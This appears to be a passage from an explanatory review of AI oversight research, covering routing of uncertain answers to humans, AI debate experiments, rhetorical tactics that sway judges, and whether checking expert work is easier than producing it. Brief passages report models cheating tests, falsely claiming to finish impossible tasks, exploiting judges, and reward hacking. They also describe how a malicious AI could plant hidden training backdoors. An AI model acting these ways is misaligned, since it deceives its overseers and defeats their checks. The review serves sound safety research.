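In Jain and colleagues' second round, 39.5% of the fact-checker's uncertain answers were wrong (*w*). Single unaided raters corrected 61.5% of these wrong answers (*c*) but replaced 28.7% of the right ones with wrong answers (*e*). Out of every 100 uncertain answers, they therefore corrected about 24 and spoiled about 17. The fact-checker was more accurate when it was more confident, and the sentences that were hard for it were less hard for people, who could search the web.

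In Xu and colleagues' study, the model was wrong even more often, 62% of the time, on the questions it was least confident about. But people without help did worse than the model on the same questions, so sending those questions to people made the results worse on average. Sending people the questions a model is unsure about helps only when they can answer them more accurately than the model.

In Shi and colleagues' study, people often knew better than the model, but its confidence did not show where. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked, and this apparent certainty prevented 39 corrections that people would have made. Low confidence was also a better sign that people could help on some tasks than on others. When Sonnet's answers to cultural questions were split, people won 33 of the 50 disagreements in which one side was right,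 compared with 11 of 28 on reasoning puzzles. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence carried no information about whether it was right on deception tasks, which are among those where an overseer would most want to know.

Jain and colleagues studied a single task, fact-checking, and had trained their AI for it. The two later studies tested whether one method would work across many tasks with general-purpose models. Routing may therefore still help where an organisation can check, for each task, that people do better than the model on the cases where its confidence is low.

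Suggested answers can also undermine routing uncertain cases to people. Sonnet was unsure about the insider-trading report, so a router would have sent it to people. The raters who worked alone would have given the right answer, but those who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers would have given the wrong one.

### What is left when the model is right 99% of the time

The opportunity to correct a model can never exceed its error rate. With Sonnet, people corrected 36.7% of the model's errors without help and 20.6% with suggested answers. Working alone, they gave wrong answers to 23.7% of the questions Sonnet got right. The table applies these figures to more accurate models, assuming the rates stay the same.

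| Model accuracy | Errors per 10,000 answers | Corrected without help | Corrected with suggestions | Right answers that unaided people get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 3,470 | 1,273 | 715 | 1,550 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 367 | 206 | 2,137 |
| 99% | 100 | 37 | 21 | 2,350 |

If the model is 99% accurate, always picking the better of its answer and an unaided person's would raise accuracy to 99.37%. If people saw the model's suggestions first, that would fall to 99.21%. For every 10,000 answers, a real router would have to find the 37 useful corrections by unaided people among 2,350 harmful changes. By the condition above, it should send people only groups of answers in which the model is wrong at least 39% of the time, about 40 times its usual error rate. With suggestions, that threshold rises to 44%, because people correct fewer errors.

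The assumption that people's rates stay the same is probably optimistic, because of the selection effect described earlier. The assumption is also hard to test, since researchers tend to leave out tasks that models have nearly mastered. Xu and colleagues dropped a set of factual questions from their routing tests because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% correctly and people answered 81.7%, which left at most 1.7 points of accuracy to gain.

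A gain of 0.37 points would still remove more than a third of the model's remaining errors, which could matter a great deal if one of them could cause serious harm. Jain and colleagues also give reasons to keep people involved that do not depend on such gains in accuracy. On questions about what people want, human judgement defines the right answer. And if an AI might be sabotaging the ratings, someone else needs to check it, however accurate it has been so far.

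## Does debate between AIs help people find the truth?

When an AI suggests an answer, people often accept it even when they would have done better alone. In a debate, a second AI argues for a different answer and tries to show what is wrong with the first. Researchers have tested debates on human judges since at least 2022. Debate helped judges most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges could not read.

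### How the game works

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a game for training AI systems.

1. Two copies of a model receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements. Each can defend its own answer or attack the other's, and each sees what the other has written.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the more truthful and useful information.
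4. The winner gets a reward and the loser gets a matching penalty. Developers train the model on these results, so it keeps playing against a better version of itself.

Suppose a user asks whether a program is safe to run. One AI says yes, and another says no because line 40 deletes the user's files. The first replies that line 40 deletes only temporary copies. The judge can settle the dispute by reading that line, without understanding the rest of the program.

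Debate might let people supervise work they could never check in full. An argument with ten steps, each resting on ten smaller steps, and so on for six levels, ends in a million basic statements. If the argument contains a mistake, an opponent who knows where it is can name the faulty step at each level, leaving the judge with one statement to check after six exchanges. Irving and colleagues made a similar argument with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises their conclusion that a judge with limited computing time could correctly answer any question in a very large class called PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly.

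The training rewards honesty only if honest debaters tend to win, so Irving and colleagues had to assume that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. That assumption can fail if the honest debater can't find the flaw, or if the judge doesn't recognise it or prefers the liar's style. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had no evidence from human judges about whether the assumption holds. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, and debate in ordinary language was still only a proposal.

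Most experiments with people test a simpler version of debate. Researchers assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, then count how often the judge picks the right one. When the judge picks wrongly, an error has escaped, and training on that verdict would have rewarded the debater who argued for the wrong answer.

### Debates about a story the judge could read

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words, supporting each argument with one to three excerpts. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the whole story available. Some also saw the excerpts, and others saw both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made people more accurate,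 but adding the arguments did not clearly improve accuracy further.

The writers had not responded to each other, so the judges saw no refutation. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the group added counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully chosen judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and the excerpts, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments too. Wrong verdicts rose from 17.5% to 20.7%, and judges abstained on the rest. None of these differences was statistically significant.

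These judges could also find the answer by reading the story, and time spent on the arguments left them less time to read it. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about judges who see the evidence only through the debaters.

### Debates about a story the judge could not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created that situation by hiding the story from the judge. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could read the story and show the judge short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could stop or, for a small penalty, continue.

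The comparison was consultancy, the one-sided baseline described earlier. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, and their judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average.

Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer won 40% of the time, so judges caught the wrong answer 60% of the time. Debaters who argued for a wrong answer won 16% of the time. If developers trained an AI on these verdicts, lying would be rewarded less than half as often in debate as in consultancy.

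The advantage disappeared when OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges caught it in 87% of the consultancies where it did so. When it defended the right answer, they believed it only 74% of the time. It also debated badly. In its debates, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

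Michael and colleagues' experiment was not fully controlled. They added consultancy and the AI experts months after they began collecting human debates, and the group of participants changed during the study. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team. Checks that partly corrected for these problems supported the main result.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a positive result with AI debaters. They had a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy, standing in for the judge, picked the most convincing one. Transcripts were limited to 900 words, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

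People were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 78% after a consultancy. Without a transcript, they were right 60% of the time on a smaller set of questions. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript.

Judges also knew fairly well when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. An organisation could use a rule like this to decide which verdicts to train on.

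Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because the researchers force the consultant to lie half the time. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that criticises consultancy as a benchmark when the AI cannot choose which answer to defend. GPT-4-Turbo chose the right answer to these questions 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. A person who accepted the model's own answer would probably have been right more often than the person who judged its debates. Debate would have to prove useful in cases where people cannot trust the AI to report what it believes, and neither experiment included a model that lied on its own initiative.

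### What happened when the AI became more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI was, and the effect on accuracy went in opposite directions in consultancy and debate.

They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of optimisation. An AI judge decided the matches. As in chess, each debater received a rating based on its wins and losses, with separate ratings for defending right answers and wrong ones. Let *g* be the first rating minus the second. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is

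1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

If the debater arguing for the right answer and the one arguing for the wrong answer have equal ratings, the judge is right half the time. The 76% accuracy that AI judges reached with the best debaters corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. Accuracy depends only on this gap, so if training raised both ratings by 100 points, the debates would become more convincing but the judge's accuracy would not change.

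In the tournament, the gap between how well debaters defended true and false answers grew as they became more persuasive overall. Optimising a model to win helped it more when it defended the truth, and judges became more accurate.

In consultancy, no opponent rebuts the consultant when it argues for a wrong answer. If judges accept a share *c* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, and the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, the judges' accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *w*) / 2. Khan and colleagues found that optimisation raised *w* more than *c*, so accuracy fell. They suggest that the models already argued well for right answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The model that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval also argued without an opponent, so it is closer to a consultant than to a debater.

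The evidence for these trends comes mainly from AI judges. In a smaller test, people judged debates by two weaker models and were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the trend predicts, but the questions were different. People were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, even though AI judges had rated those models far apart, so people and AI judges may find different things persuasive. Michael and colleagues' results also fit the trends. Accuracy was higher with skilled human experts than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%), but these differences were not statistically significant.

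"More persuasive" also had a narrow meaning in these experiments. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer. Khan and colleagues capped the length of arguments because AI judges preferred longer ones. In the studies of political persuasion described earlier, an AI gained much of its advantage by writing more. Limiting length and rewarding accurate quotation may explain why judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

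### When there is nothing to quote

Hiding the story from the judge is a convenient stand-in for a gap in ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that it leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas a weaker AI judge might be unable to follow the arguments at all, which would make its verdicts noisy. A judge who lacks only the text can understand each piece of evidence once someone shows it to them, but a person judging a dispute in advanced mathematics may see all the evidence and still not understand it.

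The quotation tool matters just as much. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge would have no way to find out. In their tests with AI judges, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not use verified quotations, and it was highest when they could only quote. So in these debates, much of the benefit came from the quotations, and free argument helped the side that was wrong.

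Even with quotations, a judge has to notice what is missing. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind 161 wrong verdicts. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. In a debate, an opponent can present that evidence if they find it. But in 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

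Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields could use different evidence, such as simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. But they expect stronger models to know things that no tool can easily verify.

The results are less consistent when debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges on a wide range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy, but when the debaters had no hidden text, it did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. Because the judges were AIs, the study does not measure how well people would do. In 2024, David Rein had AIs debate about code before people with no programming experience, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the findings as mostly negative.

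Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the largest recent test of this kind with people. Their 507 participants judged statements about scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules. In each debate, one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, with three turns each. Neither had a text to quote from. For each topic, the researchers recruited about as many people who started with a false belief as with a true one.

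The share of participants who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate and 53 of them were right at the end. A group that size guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The participants also started below 50%, so a debate that only made them doubt their first belief would have raised their accuracy towards 50%. Debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not, but their final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are too close to tell apart in groups of this size.

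The participants' confidence was also a weaker guide to whether they were right than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. When Carro and colleagues combined these participants' verdicts with those of others who had read a debate before a group discussion, the most confident 28% of verdicts were right only 75% of the time.

| Experiment | What judges could read | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy after debate |
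|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The whole story, for up to five minutes | 74.8% with excerpts only | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations | 74% with a consultant | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations | 80% with a consultant | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations | 78% with a consultant | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | 48.8% with a consultant | 57.6% |

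In the table, debate most clearly helped people answer questions about fiction when they could not read the story themselves but could trust the quotations from it. The experiments also used different people, questions and models, so the table cannot show how much of the variation comes from the quotations.

### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

An honest debater may find the right evidence and still lose to an opponent who performs better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both AIs had the whole story and could use only facts from it, but the judge had not read it. The debaters described the scene, made their accusations and then gave rebuttals.

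The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tactics: giving undue weight to information introduced early, reasoning with logical fallacies, using professional jargon, or writing at greater length. They did this sometimes for the side with the culprit and sometimes for the side with the innocent suspect. Each story had two versions of every combination of tactic and side, plus one unaltered debate, for a total of 68 dialogues. Each of the 369 participants judged one dialogue and received a bonus for identifying the culprit.

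The tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise have been evenly split, they would choose a side about 59% of the time when it used a tactic and about 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for the separate tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the tactics work as a group, but it doesn't establish which ones work. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have come from that reason rather than from their length.

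The way Liu and colleagues chose the dialogues further limits the result. Six AI models judged each manipulated dialogue, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from dialogues that had already swayed an AI judge, and a typical attempt at the same tactics might have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judges, and training against human judges could find stronger tactics than these.

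The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's turns and left the other side's text unchanged. In a live debate, the opponent could have pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon. The study shows that judges are sensitive to presentation, but it leaves the central assumption about refuting lies largely untested.

Recognising the tactic may help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who are harder to sway may also be better at spotting tricks, so this does not prove that a warning would work. Participants who mentioned physical evidence in explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations.

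The debates were not very informative. Judges were right about 52% of the time on average: 63% when the side with the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, and there were only four stories, so the difference could come from the stories themselves.

### What the theory guarantees

Researchers have also tried to prove that honest debaters can win. One obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that nobody, including that debater, can find the mistake. An opponent who can tell that the conclusion is wrong may still be unable to name a faulty step, and in the million-statement example would have no way to choose which branch to follow. Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed a protocol in 2025 to reduce this problem.

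Formal proofs about debate usually reveal little about human error. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), these proofs describe a task as a computation that occasionally requires a person's judgement, and they treat that judgement as correct by definition. They can show that the protocol needs few human judgements, but not that the person will judge well. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others (2026), who found that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting systematic errors in judgement.

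Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes, although they study a person who questions a single AI. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but one of its 50 requirements conflicts with the records. A person who checks one requirement at random has a 2% chance of finding the problem, and ten such checks raise that chance to only 18%. More checks catch more false claims, but they also make the person more likely to reject a true one by mistake. If someone does each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim passes all ten checks only about 60% of the time.

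A debating opponent could avoid this trade-off by naming the conflicting requirement, so the judge has only one thing to check. That works if the opponent can find the conflict and the judge can confirm it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment, led by William Saunders, that casts some doubt on whether judges can. Each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

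### How defenders of debate reply

Defenders of debate attribute many of the failures to poor debaters. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues found an even higher share among AI debaters. Better debaters should make fewer such mistakes, whereas a better consultant would hide evidence more skilfully. But dishonest debaters would also improve, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a winning dishonest strategy that their participants never discovered. They argue that researchers will have to train debaters hard to find out.

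Another reply is that debate may help only when judges have some minimum level of ability, as Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019. If so, debate could fail with weak judges and still work with stronger ones. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for debate unless someone can say in advance where the minimum lies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats whether people meet that minimum as a central question for experiments.

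Developers could also combine several judges' verdicts. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98% by weighting judges' votes by their confidence. Carro and colleagues used the same method with small groups, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before combining their votes brought no additional gain. Combining votes would help less against the rhetorical tactics in Liu and colleagues' study if those tactics mislead most judges in the same direction.

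Liu and colleagues think debate can be repaired. They propose checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counter-arguments before reaching a verdict, as some courts and debating competitions do. They have not tested these checklists. Defenders of debate can also point out that both debaters would learn the same tactics in training, so neither would have the one-sided advantage that the researchers created. But the tactics would cancel out only if they helped a true case as much as a false one.

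An imperfect judge may still be useful for training. If the true side wins 58% of debates, a model trained on many debates earns more reward on average by defending the truth. But even then, training rewards the wrong answer on any kind of question where judges prefer the wrong side more than half the time, and more debates reinforce that answer.

Most of the evidence from training AIs to debate comes from studies with AI judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and others (2026) improved accuracy on mathematical problems by training debaters with a weaker AI as judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and others (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking than training on feedback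 from a single AI. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing the intended task.

People may respond to debate differently from AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. If two AI judges can react so differently to the same debates, neither can safely stand in for human judges.

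## Is checking expert-level work easier than producing it?

Critics and debates are meant to give the overseer something small to judge, such as a quotation or a line of code. If AI systems do alignment research, as Jan Leike proposes, people will have to judge whole research results that would have taken them months to produce. His plan depends on such results being much easier to judge than to produce.

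"Easier" can mean that checking takes less time or that the checker reliably reaches the right verdict. A reviewer who reads a paper in three hours and misses its main flaw has saved time but let an error through. Most of the everyday evidence for Leike's principle is about time, but oversight also depends on correct verdicts.

### The case that judging is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike points out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers judge their staff's work in far less time than the work takes to do. He also notes that checking is hard for buyers of nutritional supplements, who would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in them. Supplements often contain less of the active ingredient than their makers claim.

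His example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). But when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

That figure measures agreement, and two committees can agree because they missed the same flaw. It is also high partly because most papers are rejected. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. If both chose at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. With 77% agreement, each committee would reject about 46% of the papers the other accepted. The reviews clearly contain information, as Leike says, but a single committee's approval is weak evidence that a paper is good.

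Computer scientists state the principle more exactly. They use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP for the class in which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Suppose someone has to set 50 switches so that they satisfy a long list of conditions. There are about a million billion possible settings, but checking one only requires going down the list. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

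Saunders and colleagues use complexity theory to compare ways of training AI. They treat a person as a computer with limited time and the AI as one without limits. An AI trained to imitate people can only learn to solve problems that people can solve, which corresponds to P. With RLHF, people only have to recognise a good solution, which corresponds to NP.

A critic extends what an overseer can check. Suppose an evacuation plan for a building with 30 corridors must work whichever corridors a fire blocks. Blocked corridors can combine in about a billion ways, too many for a person to check. But if a critic names one combination that traps people, the overseer can check just that one. The overseer approves the plan if the critic can't find one. Each further round of criticism corresponds to a harder class of problems.

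The analogy assumes that a quick check exists and that people always carry it out correctly. Saunders and colleagues also note that the gap between producing and judging depends on the task. For instance, someone may know how to smile for a photograph without being able to explain why another smile looks false.

### Where producing is easier

NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it can't show that most problems are like that. Some things are easier to produce than to check. It's easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

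Multiplying large primes is another task whose result is harder to check than to produce. A computer can easily multiply two 300-digit primes, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Leike similarly points out that signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and that it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

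Defenders of the principle reply that overseers can refuse work that is hard to check. For example, they can ask for a program that obviously stops, or for the two prime numbers along with their product. This is a good reply when the producer can supply such evidence, but it fails if the evidence is misleading. Overseers who refuse hard-to-check work will also reject some correct work.

Confirming that work has no flaws is harder than confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people can confirm a bug that an AI points out more easily than they could find it, and then they know the code is bad. But to accept the code, they need reason to believe that no serious bug remains. If an AI critic reports no bugs, that is reassuring only to the extent that the critic is thorough.

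*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly check that it works. The same person couldn't tell whether the site exposes users' private messages, because that would require ruling out every weakness an attacker could use.

Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He also leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when running it would be dangerous, since rewriting it from scratch might take less effort than finding a hidden flaw.

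In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, is over whether solutions are generally easy to check. He argues that if they are, people can delegate almost any kind of work, but otherwise a buyer often can't tell good work from bad, and hiring a more capable worker doesn't fix that.

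Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, so human researchers would have this difficulty too. This is a good reason to think that experts can recognise a correct solution, but they could do that and still accept many wrong ones. In the terms used earlier, the argument supports a low false alarm rate, while oversight also needs a high detection rate.

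How much the principle helps therefore depends on whether the work's correctness is settled by a computer, an experiment or an expert's judgement.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reliable checker can make expert-level work easier to verify. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and published its proof attempts. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. By August, OpenAI could avoid much of that review by producing proofs that a computer could check. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented such proofs for results on ten long-standing open problems, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space.

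The post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of how it produced the solutions. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, using computation that would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. People then worked with Astra to write the arguments up as papers. Finally, Astra translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Quartz (2026), the manuscript ran to 249 pages and the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

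Anyone with a computer can check the Lean files without mathematical skill, and a persuasive style can't influence the result. But Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement in the file. People still have to check that this statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

Small differences between a formal statement and its intended meaning can matter. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order." A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because nothing in it says that the output must contain the same items as the input. Formal definitions can also differ from the usual ones. In Lean's standard mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, so a formal claim about fractions can be true in cases where it would be meaningless in ordinary mathematics.

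Reviewers must also check the assumptions. Authors can add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and a contradictory set of axioms can be used to prove anything. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so this check is quick. Reading the statement takes longer because a reviewer has to follow every definition it depends on, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. An expert also has to decide whether the paper describes the same argument as the formal proof, and whether the result is interesting.

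Checking has less of an advantage over producing with software, because writing down in formal language everything a program should and shouldn't do can take as much work as writing the program. Some aims of alignment research have no agreed formal statement. For example, nobody knows how to write "this model will not mislead its users" as a theorem, so a computer can't check a proof of it.

### Results that an experiment can check

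Experiments can test much of the research that has no proof to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes this work from conceptual research, which he defines as research that neither experiments nor formal methods help much to evaluate. Coming up with a new idea about how brain cells reabsorb a chemical takes conceptual thinking, but if an AI proposed one, biologists could probably test it.

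Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that several parts of alignment research already have measures of progress. One of them is the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers. Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one and compare it with the same strong model trained on correct answers:

share recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

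If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% after learning from the weak one and 80% after learning from correct answers, the training method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. AI agents can try thousands of methods and keep those that score best, and a person can confirm the scores by rerunning the tests.

As with a formal statement, someone has to decide whether the number measures the right thing, because a weak model's mistakes may not resemble the mistakes people would make when supervising a system that knows more than they do. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that alignment research depends heavily on such judgements because researchers can't safely measure what they care about. They can't release a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as how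 it behaves in a test.

Even experimental work that seems simple involves choices that can spoil the result. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could learn from the file name what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

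Models can also try to pass the check instead of doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. A person who knows the task is impossible needs only to read the answer, but on a real research problem it's possible that nobody knows this.

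### How many errors expert reviewers find

When neither proofs nor experiments can settle whether work is correct, people rely on experts. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested how well this works at the BMJ, a medical journal. They inserted nine major methodological errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 of the journal's reviewers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training courses made little difference.

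Each reviewer found about 30% of the major errors. If reviewers missed errors independently, three together would find about 66%, but a real panel would probably find fewer because some errors are easier to see than others. Reviewing took far less time than running a medical trial, which fits Leike's claim about effort, but each reviewer missed most of the major errors.

The study covered errors that human researchers might make, in papers that nobody had optimised to get past reviewers. AI-written research might contain other kinds of errors or be optimised to pass review, and either could make it harder to check. It could also arrive faster, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to face pressure to hurry. If an AI can produce a paper for a few dollars, three hours of a reviewer's time may cost more than the paper, even if a person would have needed 1,000 hours to write it.

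### Human checkpoints in AI-run social science

An experiment that put people at a few chosen points in the research process provides more encouraging evidence. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out whole social-science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used four datasets, including population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

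In one version, the AI did everything, including writing its own code. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and publication. Three experts judged 100 studies from each version without being told which version they came from. They found critical failures in 72% of the studies the AI did alone and 16% of those done with fixed programs and human approval.

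Zhu and colleagues then ran 80 more studies to separate the two changes. Each cell of the table gives the failure rate in 20 studies.

| | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

The checkpoints lowered the failure rate by 15 points in one case and 25 in the other, but with so few studies neither difference is statistically significant on its own. The checkpoints also had extra AI agents attached to them, so some of the improvement may have come from the agents rather than from people.

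The scoring favours the checkpoints too. Zhu and colleagues counted a person's refusal to publish a flawed study as a success, because the error went no further. That is reasonable for measuring escaped errors, but a person who refused every study would have had a failure rate of zero. The experts found that 35% of the studies with checkpoints lacked a credible method for establishing cause, but only 16% counted as failures. At least 19% therefore had this weakness without counting as failures, presumably because someone had refused to publish them. Recorded refusals may also have shown the experts which version they were judging.

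Still, the studies themselves seem to have improved. The experts judged the causal method credible in 65% of studies with checkpoints and fixed programs, and in 31% of those the AI ran alone. Invented references and similar fabrications were the main problem in 21 of the failed studies without these safeguards and in three with them. Failures of causal method fell less, from 15 to five. Deciding whether a causal argument holds takes more judgement than looking up a reference.

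In one study, an AI compared rural residents with city dwellers in China to estimate whether a rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the scheme. A fixed program ran a standard statistical test on data from before the scheme and found that the groups were already diverging. The AI's early drafts understated the problem, and the person at the final checkpoint refused to approve publication. That decision was sound partly because the program had already exposed the flaw.

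The experiment doesn't show whether checking took little effort. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at each checkpoint or how often different people would have reached the same decision. The experiment does suggest that an organisation can improve human review by giving reviewers the results of checks that a computer can run reliably.

### Splitting a vague question into parts

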